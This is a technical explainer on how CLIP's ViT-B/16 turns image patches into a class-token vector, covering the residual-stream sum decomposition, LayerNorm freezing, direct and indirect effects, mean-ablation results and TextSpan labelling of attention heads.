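# Class-Token and Patch-Token Residual Streams in Vision Transformers

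## How CLIP turns image patches into one vector

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches, much as a language model processes a sentence as a sequence of words. OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in 2021. It pairs an image network, often a ViT, with a text network. Training teaches the two networks to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption, so anyone can search or sort pictures by writing a description.

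The ViT keeps one vector for each image patch, called a patch token, and one for an extra input that corresponds to no part of the image, called the class token (often written [CLS]). Every layer changes all of these vectors, but CLIP uses only the class token's final vector in the comparison with text. So information from the patches can affect the output only by first reaching the class token's vector. Explaining a CLIP output by pointing to a region of the image therefore requires some account of how the patch tokens and the class token interact.

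Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the ViT in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* and trained it to sort images into a fixed list of classes. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used the ViT in CLIP with minor changes and trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. One of their models, ViT-B/16, is small enough to follow from input to output. The B stands for "base" size, and the 16 is the side length of each patch in pixels.

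### From pixels to 197 vectors

ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, 196 in all, each 16 × 16 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. One learned matrix $E$ maps these to a vector of 768 numbers, which is the starting point of a patch token. The input and output sizes match by coincidence; in the larger ViT-L/14, a patch of 588 numbers becomes a vector of 1,024.

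The network places the class token, a learned vector of the same length, in front of these 196 vectors. It then adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 vectors, with a different embedding for each place in the sequence. Without position embeddings, the later layers would have no information about where in the image each patch came from.

CLIP differs from the original ViT at this point, because Radford and colleagues inserted an extra LayerNorm before the first block. LayerNorm is a rescaling step that recurs throughout the network:

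$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's 768 numbers, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors that rescale and shift each coordinate. This step brings long and short vectors to a common scale. MMSelfSup, an open-source library of vision models, includes an adaptation of CLIP's code that applies the position embedding and this first LayerNorm to the class token as well as the patches. Neither operation adds image information to the class token, so it enters the first block with the same values for every image.

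### What one block does

Twelve blocks follow, identical in build but each with its own weights. A block consists of an attention layer and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network). Write $z_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after block $l$, with $i=0$ for the class token and $i=1,\dots,196$ for the patches. Then

$$\hat z_i^{\,l} = z_i^{\,l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_i^{\,l}\big(\mathrm{LN}(z_0^{\,l-1}),\dots,\mathrm{LN}(z_{196}^{\,l-1})\big), \qquad z_i^{\,l} = \hat z_i^{\,l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\,l}\big(\mathrm{LN}(\hat z_i^{\,l})\big)$$

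Each layer computes an update from a normalised copy of the vectors and adds it to the originals. The running vector at one position is called the residual stream, so there is one class stream and there are 196 patch streams. At the end of the network, each stream equals its starting vector plus 24 updates, twelve from attention layers and twelve from MLPs. Layers only add to the stream, so a later layer can remove an earlier update only by adding a vector that cancels it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) based their analysis in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* on this property, because a sum can be separated into its terms.

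An attention layer works through several heads in parallel, twelve of them in ViT-B/16. Each head has its own matrices. With $x_i$ for the normalised vector at position $i$, and leaving out constant terms, a head computes three shorter vectors of 64 numbers each:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The query at position $i$ determines which positions will count for $i$. The key at position $j$ determines how readily $j$ counts for others, and the value at $j$ is the content that moves if it does. The head compares the query with every key and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

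$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_{m=0}^{196}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{64})}$$

Its output at position $i$ is the weighted average of the values, mapped back up to 768 numbers by a fourth matrix:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j=0}^{196} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The attention layer adds the sum of its twelve heads' outputs to stream $i$. For the class token, every head in every block has a row of 197 weights, 196 for the patches and one for the class token itself. How much a patch contributes through a head depends on the size and direction of $W_O v_j$ as well as on the patch's weight.

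GPT-type language models restrict attention to earlier tokens, but in a ViT every token can attend to every other. Joseph points out in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that this makes it harder to tell which way information is flowing. Information passes in both directions between the class token and the patches, and also among the patches themselves. After the first block, a patch stream can already hold information from the far corner of the image.

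The MLP does nothing of the sort. It acts on one position at a time:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The MLP's first matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, GELU transforms each of them, and the second matrix brings the result back to 768. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones towards zero. The MLP can rework anything in a stream, but both it and LayerNorm operate on each position separately. Attention is the only step in the network that moves information between positions.

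The class token and the patch tokens pass through the same weights, with no separate $W_Q$ or MLP for either kind. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, question this sharing and experiment with separate weights. In CLIP as Radford and colleagues built it, however, the class token and a patch token behave differently only because the vectors at their positions differ.

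### From the class token to a label

After the twelfth block CLIP discards the 196 patch vectors. The class token's vector goes through a final LayerNorm and then through a projection matrix $P$, which takes it from 768 numbers to 512:

$$f(I) = P\,\mathrm{LN}(z_0^{12})$$

The 512-dimensional space is the joint space, where image vectors and text vectors meet. The text network is a transformer as well. It ends in a similar way, with the vector at a marker for the end of the text, a LayerNorm and a projection of its own, which yields $g(t)$ for a text $t$. The score of an image against a text is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

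$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t) = \frac{f(I)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}$$

To label a photograph as "cat" or "dog", a user writes two prompts, "A photo of a cat." and "A photo of a dog.", and runs each through CLIP's text network. For a photograph of a cat, the image vector's cosines with the two text vectors might be 0.27 and 0.22 (invented figures). CLIP multiplies the cosines by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and converts the results to probabilities with a softmax, the same function that produces attention weights. At the cap, the scores are 27 and 22, and "cat" gets a probability of about 99.3%. A cosine difference of 0.05 is enough for near certainty, so fairly small changes to the class token's final vector can flip the label.

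This procedure is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies class names but no labelled example images. ImageNet, a standard benchmark, has 1,000 labels instead of two. Radford and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points by using the template "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name, and by a further 3.5 points by averaging the text vectors of 80 templates. Their best model, a ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel input, reached 76.2% in 2021. Much of the later research uses OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation trained on other data. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues measured the accuracy of its ViT-B/16 at 70.22%, as the baseline for their experiments.

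The training objective uses the same scores. Radford and colleagues fed CLIP batches of $N = 32{,}768$ images with their captions and computed the cosine $c_{nm}$ of every image $n$ with every caption $m$. With $s$ for the learned factor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,c_{nn}}}{\sum_m e^{s\,c_{nm}}} + \log\frac{e^{s\,c_{nn}}}{\sum_m e^{s\,c_{mn}}}\right]$$

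The first term is small when image $n$ matches its own caption better than it matches the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when caption $n$ matches its own image better than it matches the other images. The formula uses only $f(I)$, the class token's final vector, from the image side.

### How the two kinds of token differ by design

The class stream begins with no information about the image, whereas each patch stream begins as a linear function of its own pixels. In the first block, the class token's query is the same for every image, and only the patches' keys and values differ. Any difference between two images' class streams must therefore enter through attention at some layer, because the MLPs can amplify or transform a difference but can't create one.

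CLIP's loss does not constrain the patch vectors that leave block 12, the last block. Block 12's attention layer uses the patch vectors as they stand after block 11, and later changes to them cannot affect the output. The patch streams in blocks 1 to 11 do receive a training signal, because a later attention layer can carry their content to the class token. Block 12's MLP is the last to modify the patch vectors, but it is trained only through the class token's position. Anyone who treats patch vectors from CLIP's last layer as descriptions of the patches is therefore assuming something that training did not directly ensure.

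The simplest way to remove this gap is to drop the class token and average the final patch vectors, so that each one contributes directly to the output and the loss. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried this in 2020 on their supervised ViT. It did very badly at first, but they traced the failure to the learning rate, and with a suitable one it performed about as well as the class token. They had kept the class token mainly to stay close to transformers for text. CLIP's convolutional versions also pool, using a single attention layer over the whole grid of image features.

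Training recipes have since diverged further in which tokens receive a loss. Marouani and colleagues (2026) count CLIP among the many methods that apply a loss only to the class token. Other methods apply one only to the patch tokens. Meta trained its DINOv2 models on images without captions or labels, with separate losses for the class token and the patch tokens. (Some versions also have registers, extra tokens that are neither.) Because DINOv2's patch tokens have their own loss, a finding about its patch vectors needs a separate check before it is applied to CLIP.

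### The measuring tools

Mean ablation tests how much a component matters. Gandelsman and colleagues replace a component's output with its average over the ImageNet validation images and measure how far zero-shot accuracy falls. Using the average removes the output's variation between images. They make the replacement only in the final sum and leave the outputs of later layers unchanged, so the test is narrower than rerunning the network from that point.

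A linear probe tests what information a vector contains. The researcher freezes the model, collects the vectors at one point in the model for many labelled images, and trains a linear classifier to predict the labels from them. Radford and colleagues did this with the class token's vector just before the projection $P$. A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can read the information from the vector, but not whether the model uses it.

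A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a vector into parts that a person may be able to name. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_k$ and approximates each vector $x$ by $b + \sum_k a_k(x)\,d_k$, where $b$ is a constant vector and nearly all the coefficients $a_k(x)$ are zero for any given $x$. This approximation always loses some of the original vector. Researchers usually label a direction by looking at the images or patches where its coefficient is largest.

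CLIP uses cosine similarity for its final score, and the same measure can also compare two vectors inside the network. It ranges from −1 to 1 and ignores length, so two patch vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1 even if one is ten times longer. The comparison is meaningful only when both vectors use the same coordinates, as two streams at the same layer do.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of vectors for the same images without requiring shared coordinates. Put one set in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the other in the rows of $Y$, one row per image, and subtract the average row from each. In its linear form

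$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value lies between 0 and 1 and is high when images that lie close together in one set also lie close together in the other. Rotating either set leaves it unchanged, so a class stream and a patch stream can have a CKA near 1 while the cosine between them is near 0.

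## The class token's final state written as a sum

Because layers only add to the class stream, CLIP's image vector is a sum of terms, each from a known part of the network. Gandelsman and colleagues derived this sum in 2023 and applied it to OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of CLIP's weight matrices, starts from the same formula.

### Unrolling the blocks

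Write $a^l$ for the vector that the attention layer of block $l$ adds to the class stream, and $m^l$ for the vector that the MLP of the same block adds. The last block then gives

$$z_0^{12} = z_0^{11} + a^{12} + m^{12}$$

Replacing $z_0^{11}$ by $z_0^{10} + a^{11} + m^{11}$, and continuing down to the first block, leaves

$$z_0^{12} = z_0^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{12} a^l + \sum_{l=1}^{12} m^l$$

This sum is exact. The network's non-linear steps are inside $a^l$ and $m^l$, but once CLIP has processed an image, each of these is a list of 768 numbers.

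The attention terms split further, by head and by source token (a token from which the class token collects a value). With $i$ for the source token, and constant terms left aside for now,

$$a^l = \sum_{h=1}^{12}\sum_{i=0}^{196} \alpha_{0i}^{l,h}\, W_O^{l,h} W_V^{l,h}\,\mathrm{LN}(z_i^{l-1})$$

The projection $P$ is a matrix, so projecting a sum gives the same result as projecting its pieces and adding them. Leaving out the final LayerNorm until later, define

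$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_{0i}^{l,h}\, W_O^{l,h} W_V^{l,h}\,\mathrm{LN}(z_i^{l-1})$$

and the image vector becomes

$$f(I) = P z_0^0 + \sum_{l,h,i} c_{i,l,h} + \sum_{l} P m^l$$

Each $c_{i,l,h}$ is the contribution of source token $i$ through head $h$ of layer $l$. For one image, ViT-B/16 produces 12 × 12 × 197 = 28,368 of them, alongside one starting term and twelve MLP terms. All of these vectors lie in the joint space, so each has a dot product with a text vector $g(t)$. The dot product is positive if the term pushes the image vector towards the text vector and negative if it pushes the image vector away from it. These dot products add up to $f(I)\cdot g(t)$.

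### Adding up by head or by source token

Nobody can read 28,368 vectors one at a time, so Gandelsman and colleagues group them in two ways:

$$c_{\text{head}}^{l,h} = \sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{\text{token}}^{i} = \sum_{l,h} c_{i,l,h}$$

Summing over source tokens leaves one vector per head, 144 in ViT-B/16, but discards where in the image the content came from. These vectors are useful for studying what a particular head does. Summing over layers and heads instead leaves one vector per source token. Taking the dot product of each vector with a text vector and arranging the results on the 14 × 14 grid of patches gives a heatmap.

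In *TraceCLIP*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) sum over the heads within each layer but not across layers, which gives the patch-to-class contribution of one patch at one layer. As printed, their formula applies $P$ without first applying the final LayerNorm.

When decomposing by source token, Gandelsman and colleagues write the image vector as $f(I) = \sum_i c_{\text{token}}^i$, a sum of attention terms that leaves out the starting vector and the MLP terms. Their ablations suggest that the omission reduces accuracy only slightly in the three models they tested, but the derivation does not imply this. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) keeps the sum exact by collecting the omitted terms in a remainder $\epsilon$.

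### The same sum for a patch stream

A patch stream obeys the same formula, with patch $p$ in place of the class token and $j$ for the source token:

$$z_p^{12} = z_p^0 + \sum_{l,h,j} \alpha_{pj}^{l,h}\,W_O^{l,h}W_V^{l,h}\,\mathrm{LN}(z_j^{l-1}) + \sum_l \mathrm{MLP}^l\big(\mathrm{LN}(\hat z_p^{\,l})\big)$$

Patch streams differ from the class stream in their starting vector. In the class stream, $z_0^0$ is the same for every image, so subtracting the sums for two images cancels it and leaves only the attention and MLP terms. In a patch stream, $z_p^0$ does not cancel because it depends on the pixels of patch $p$. An MLP in a patch stream can therefore process image content in the first block even if attention has brought nothing from other patches.

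The class token also attends to itself. In the first block, its value vector is the same for every image. Only the weight on that vector varies, because the softmax divides a total weight of one between the class token and the patches.

The derivation puts no limit on how much image-specific content the class token's MLP terms carry.

Liu and colleagues applied the sum to patch tokens in the last block, where a patch's final state is the block's input plus an attention output plus an MLP output. They projected these terms into the joint image-text space and compared them with the names of objects in COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled boxes. In CLIP ViT-B/16, averaging the vectors inside a box picked the right name for 5.2% of objects using the block's input, 35.7% using the attention output, and 15.1% using the two added together, so adding the block's input made the attention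 output harder to match with text.

### LayerNorm and the leftover constant

CLIP applies a LayerNorm to the class token's final vector before projecting it. LayerNorm is not linear because its divisor, $s = \sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$ (where $\epsilon$ is LayerNorm's tiny constant), depends on the whole vector. Normalising the terms of the sum separately and then adding them would therefore give the wrong result.

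Gandelsman and colleagues deal with this by recording the mean $\mu$ and the divisor $s$ as CLIP processes the image and then treating them as fixed numbers. The scale goes into the projection matrix:

$$f(I) = \tilde P z_0^{12} + k, \qquad \tilde P = \tfrac{1}{s}\,P\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma), \qquad k = P\Big(\beta - \tfrac{\mu}{s}\gamma\Big)$$

Using $\tilde P$ instead of $P$ in the earlier formulas makes the pieces, together with $k$, add up exactly to the image vector that CLIP computed. The same method is common in work on language models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains that holding the standard deviation constant makes LayerNorm linear without changing the result. The drawback is that $\tilde P$ differs from image to image.

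The LayerNorms inside the blocks don't require this treatment, because each one acts on a layer's input, and the sum uses the layer's output unchanged.

No layer or token produced the remaining vector, $k$. Gandelsman and colleagues divide it equally among the attention terms, so in ViT-B/16 each $c_{i,l,h}$ receives $k/28{,}368$, and the starting vector and the MLPs receive none. This split is a convention, since the image vector would be the same if they divided $k$ in any other shares that add up to one, or listed it as a separate term.

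Part of $k$ can be divided naturally among the pieces. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one could subtract from each piece its own mean instead of spreading $\mu$ evenly. Only the part from $\beta$ would then need an arbitrary rule. An attention layer's output bias raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because it is a learned constant that belongs to no single head.

### A worked example

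Suppose a toy network, with invented numbers, has two patches, A and B, and one attention head per layer. We measure only each piece's component along a text vector of length 1. In the last attention layer, the class token's attention weights are 0.6 on patch A, 0.3 on patch B and 0.1 on itself. The corresponding projected values have components of 2.0, −0.5 and 0.4 along the text vector before division by the scale $s$, which is 2. For now, $k$ is zero.

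| Piece | Along the text direction | After dividing by $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A: 0.6 × 2.0 | 1.20 | 0.600 |
| Patch B: 0.3 × (−0.5) | −0.15 | −0.075 |
| Class token: 0.1 × 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Starting vector | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Earlier attention layers | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| All MLPs | −0.20 | −0.100 |
| Total | 1.04 | 0.520 |

The total of 0.52 is $f(I)\cdot g(t)$, and dividing it by the length of $f(I)$ would give CLIP's cosine score. Patch B receives nearly a third of the attention but lowers the total, because its value points away from $g(t)$.

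Now suppose $k$ measures 0.30 along the text direction, which raises the total to 0.82. Splitting $k$ equally among the three source tokens in the table moves patch B's contribution from −0.075 to +0.025, while giving $k$ its own row leaves it at −0.075. The computation is the same in both cases, so a small contribution can change sign solely because of how we allocate $k$.

This matters for heatmaps. With equal shares, every position receives the same amount, $k\cdot g(t)/197$ in ViT-B/16. The ranking of the patches doesn't change, but the whole map moves up or down, and a threshold between "object" and "background" may then fall in the wrong place. To remove such bias terms, Gandelsman and colleagues subtract an average heatmap computed over the descriptions of all ImageNet classes. If $\bar g$ is the average of those text vectors, the value left at position $i$ is

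$$c_{\text{token}}^i\cdot\big(g(t)-\bar g\big)$$

The subtraction removes what each position contributes equally to the scores of all class descriptions, including the shared part of $k$. The corrected map shows which patches contribute more to this description's score than to the average description's. A uniform offset of $k\cdot(g(t)-\bar g)/197$ remains, and it is small only if $k$ contributes about equally to every description's score.

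### Direct effects, indirect effects and causes

When $k$ is zero in the table, the direct effect of patch A's contribution is 0.60. Deleting its row while keeping every other row and the scale fixed lowers the output from 0.52 to −0.08. Gandelsman and colleagues analyzed only direct effects in their 2023 paper, and they list the absence of indirect effects among its limitations.

In a running network, the other rows would not stay fixed, because the last block's MLP receives the class stream after the attention layer has added to it. Suppose the MLP row would be +0.10 without patch A's contribution, instead of −0.20. The output would then be 0.07, with $s$ still held at 2. Removing the contribution therefore lowers the output by 0.45, the sum of a direct effect of 0.60 and an indirect effect of −0.15.

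The LayerNorm scale would change too. If $s$ fell to 1.6 once patch A's contribution was gone, the output with the original MLP row would be −0.10 rather than −0.08. Researchers have measured this discrepancy in language models, where the output is a score for each possible next word. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares frozen-scale readings of individual neurons in GPT-2 with readings from actual replacement and finds that they differ only in magnitude. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) makes a similar comparison for every attention head in GPT-2 Small and finds an average error of about 49% of the average effect. The error is zero in a version of the model retrained to work without LayerNorm, so freezing the scale causes all of it.

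CLIP is probably less exposed to this problem, because it compares directions. If $\beta$ were zero and each piece had its own mean subtracted, changing $s$ would rescale the image vector without changing its direction, so every cosine would stay the same. When $\beta$ is non-zero, $s$ changes the balance between $P\beta$ and the other terms, so the cosines can change. None of the measurements above comes from CLIP, so the size of this remaining effect is an open question.

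The sum is exact, but it doesn't fully explain what caused the class token's final state. Patch A's value of 2.0 comes from its stream after eleven blocks of exchange with the rest of the image. If that value would have been only 1.0 without patch B's additions to the stream, then half of patch A's 0.60 depends on patch B. In the table, patch B's contribution is −0.075, but it also added 0.30 through patch A. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) states that the token named in a contribution is a token at the input of that component, not a piece of the original image.

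Attention weights cause a similar difficulty because they depend on each other. Masking patch A before the softmax would raise patch B's weight to 0.75 and the class token's to 0.25. The output would fall to about −0.16, twice as far below zero as it would from deleting the row, even before any MLP's output changed. Testing whether a region of the picture caused a score requires changing that region and rerunning the network.

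Part of the indirect effect does have a formula. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, follow a single MLP neuron, one of the numbers that GELU transforms. At position $i$, neuron $n$ in layer $l$ adds its activation $p_i^{l,n}$ times a fixed vector $w^{l,n}$ to the stream. Later attention heads carry that addition to the class token. Leaving out LayerNorm, the neuron's second-order effect on the image vector is

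$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{K} p_i^{l,n}\,\alpha_{0i}^{l',h}\;P\,W_O^{l',h}W_V^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}$$

where $K$ is the number of patches. An MLP output at a patch position does not appear in the class token's sum at all, so its direct effect is exactly zero. It can influence the answer only through later attention, and this formula counts the part that goes from there straight to the output.

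The formula also keeps later attention weights at their recorded values, which makes a large difference. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, replacing the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 with their averages left 29.6% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages and letting the later layers run left 52.3%. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers make up for a missing component. A component's contribution to the sum can therefore be large even if removing the component would reduce accuracy much less.

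A component can also matter when its direct contribution is small. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of self-repair in a language model, found that removing early attention layers changed the output a great deal, although those layers had almost no direct effect. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), also about language models, describes one way this can happen. If a head's output becomes relevant to the answer only after a later MLP transforms it, a direct score doesn't include that effect. In CLIP, a near-zero $c_{i,l,h}$ in an early layer is likewise weak evidence that the head or the token doesn't matter.

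### Other vision transformers

The derivation above assumes a plain ViT with a class token. Swin restricts attention to small windows and progressively merges neighbouring patches, MaxViT mixes attention with convolution, and some models average their final patch tokens instead of using a class token. To avoid a new derivation for each design, Balasubramanian and colleagues wrote RepDecompose, an algorithm that works backwards from the final vector through the recorded computation. At a linear step, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, it applies the step to each piece separately. At a non-linear step, it stops and treats the output as one piece. It freezes LayerNorm's scale, as Gandelsman and colleagues did, and divides the mean and the biases equally among the pieces. It too returns only direct contributions. In a model that averages its patch tokens, these include the starting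 vectors and MLP outputs of the patch streams.

Most of these models have no text encoder, so their components share no embedding space with text. A second algorithm, CompAlign, learns a separate linear map for each component so that the mapped components add up to a vector close in direction to CLIP's embedding of the same image. A penalty keeps each map close to a rotation, so that it cannot exaggerate a feature that was minor in the original component.

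Balasubramanian and colleagues checked the maps on DeiT-B/16, a ViT trained on ImageNet labels, because its own classifier supplies a reference description of each component. On average, 18.5% of the reference descriptions reappeared exactly after mapping, compared with 15.5% without the penalty and 8% with one map shared by all components. Near-synonyms don't count as matches, so these figures understate the agreement somewhat. Even so, the learned maps add error to text labels for DeiT and DINOv2 components that is absent from labels for CLIP components.

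CLIP's convolutional versions, based on ResNet, need no such map. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits the output of these models' attention-pooling layer by head and token. That layer alone produces the image vector, so the sum has no separate starting vector and no MLP terms.

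## Which layers and heads decide the class token's answer

In OpenCLIP's vision transformers, the last four attention layers supply most of what distinguishes one image's final class token from another's. Gandelsman and colleagues found this in 2023 by replacing terms in the sum that makes up the class token with their averages across images. The MLP terms mattered little on ImageNet. MLPs still affect the answer indirectly, because they change the patch streams that the late attention layers draw from.

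### Averaging out whole layers

Gandelsman and colleagues tested three OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-caption pairs. They replaced all the MLP terms with their averages (mean ablation), then did the same to the terms that the class token collects from itself, and then to both sets together. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent.

| Model | Nothing averaged out | MLP terms | Class token's terms from itself | Both |
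|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

Averaging out every MLP term lowers accuracy by 3.2 percentage points in ViT-B/16 and by less than two in the larger models. Averaging out the class token's attention to itself lowers it by about one point in each model. In ViT-B/16, averaging out both gives slightly higher accuracy than averaging out the MLP terms alone, so a difference of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence about any component.

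Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct effects of all attention layers up to a chosen cutoff with their averages, then moved the cutoff towards the output. Accuracy hardly changed until the cutoff reached the last four layers, where it fell drastically. In ViT-L/14, the direct effects of the first 20 attention layers are therefore nearly dispensable for predicting ImageNet labels. The patch states that matter directly are the inputs to the last four attention layers, by which point the patches have exchanged information many times.

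Mean ablation leaves a component's average in the sum, so it doesn't measure the effect of a constant contribution. This matters for the MLPs in CLIP, because Gandelsman and colleagues describe the MLPs' direct effects as close to constant. A constant contribution pushes every image's representation towards the same descriptions and can change which label scores highest.

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, removed the MLP terms and the starting vector completely, leaving only the attention heads. This lowered OpenCLIP ViT-L's average accuracy on ten datasets from 70% to 62%. The loss ranged from zero on SVHN (photographed house numbers) to 15 points on SUN397 (scenes). The constants and the datasets may each explain part of the difference from ImageNet's one-point loss, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. The claim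 that MLPs have a negligible direct effect is safe for telling ImageNet classes apart, but I wouldn't extend it to every task.

### How TextSpan labels a head

The last four layers of ViT-L/14 contain 64 heads. To find out what each head adds, Gandelsman and colleagues wrote TextSpan, an algorithm that describes a head's outputs with sentences. TextSpan starts from two sets of vectors in the joint space. The rows $C_k$ are the head's contributions to the class token for $K$ images, and the rows $R_j$ are the text vectors of $M$ candidate descriptions, projected onto the space that the head's outputs span.

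For each candidate, TextSpan takes the dot product with every image's contribution and computes how much the result varies across images. It picks the candidate with the largest variance:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \;\mathrm{Var}_k\big(R_j\cdot C_k\big)$$

It then removes that direction from every contribution,

$$C_k \leftarrow C_k - \frac{C_k\cdot R_{j^*}}{\lVert R_{j^*}\rVert^2}\,R_{j^*}$$

and from every remaining text vector in the same way, and repeats the search until it has $m$ descriptions.

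Suppose a head's outputs vary mostly with colour, and the candidates include "red image", "crimson image" and "sandy beach". If "red image" is chosen first, removing its direction leaves almost nothing of "crimson image", whose text vector pointed nearly the same way. "Sandy beach" can then come next even if it accounted for much less variance at the start. The list therefore covers different directions instead of repeating one idea. Basile and colleagues describe TextSpan as a light modification of simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an established method in signal processing.

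Gandelsman and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate 3,498 candidate sentences. They first asked for general image descriptions, then for more examples of patterns they had already found, such as colours and letters. These extra examples make a coherent list more likely for a colour head than for a head whose property the pool barely covers.

Several heads in ViT-L/14 do have strikingly uniform lists. The paper numbers the 24 layers from 0, so layer 23 is the last:

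| Head | Role | Two of its top five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "A sphere" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Location | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |

Other lists have no obvious theme. The list for head 10 of layer 20 includes "A bowl", "A laptop" and "Nostalgic pathways". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that the head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right descriptions, or several heads may make sense only together.

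To check that the descriptions capture what the model uses, they kept only the part of each late head's contribution that lies in the space spanned by its descriptions, and replaced everything else in the sum with its average. With 60 descriptions per head, ViT-L/14's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.25% to 72.77%.

That figure is weaker evidence for the words than it looks, because each head in ViT-L/14 produces only 64 numbers before $W_O$ maps them back to 1,024. Apart from constant terms, a head's contributions therefore span at most 64 dimensions, and 60 independent directions within that space cover nearly all of it, whatever their labels. The comparison with other candidate pools is more informative. At every size from 10 to 60, the ChatGPT descriptions gave higher accuracy than the same number of common English words or random vectors.

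### The shape of a head's outputs

A list of text directions works best if a head's outputs vary along a few straight lines. Basile and colleagues tested this by feeding 80,000 ImageNet images to ViT-Large versions of five kinds of model: OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP, BLIP (another image-text model), a supervised ViT and DINOv2. They estimated the dimension of each head's outputs with principal component analysis (PCA), counting how many straight directions account for 99% of the variance. They also used TwoNN, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring points and can also measure the dimension of a curved surface. For points on a circle, PCA gives two dimensions and TwoNN ideally gives one.

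In OpenCLIP's first layer, the average head had a PCA dimension of 33 and a TwoNN dimension of 20. In the last layer, the figures were 60 and 19. The outputs of late heads therefore vary in relatively few ways, but along curved surfaces that span almost all 64 available dimensions. The first principal component accounted for about half the variance in the first layer and 9% in the last. The ratio of PCA to TwoNN dimension also rose with depth in the other four models, including DINOv2, so this curvature is not specific to training with captions.

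Basile and colleagues asked whether the first principal component is enough to recover a head's label. For each of the 64 late heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-L, they matched that one direction to five descriptions and compared them with TextSpan's five. Their agreement score measures how many standard deviations the similarity between the two lists is from an average level. The score was 4.93 for a head that responds to letters, where both lists consisted entirely of letters, and 0.58 for the colour head in the table above. Only 14 of the 64 heads reached a score of 2, so for most heads one direction doesn't reproduce the TextSpan description.

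The heads' roles seem to carry over to other datasets. Basile and colleagues compared each head's principal components on ImageNet with those on 13 other datasets. Heads in early layers behaved almost identically on all of them, while in late layers only a few heads per dataset stood out. The counting head stood out on MNIST and SVHN, two datasets of digits. The colour head behaved very differently on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of greyscale drawings. Both cases fit the heads' labels, but Basile and colleagues chose to inspect them after seeing the scores.

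### Removing heads by their labels

A head's label is more convincing if it predicts the effect of removing that head. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. CLIP has to identify the type of bird but often relies on the background instead. They used the TextSpan lists to pick out location-related heads by hand, then replaced those heads' direct contributions with their averages. As a control, they did the same with ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result.

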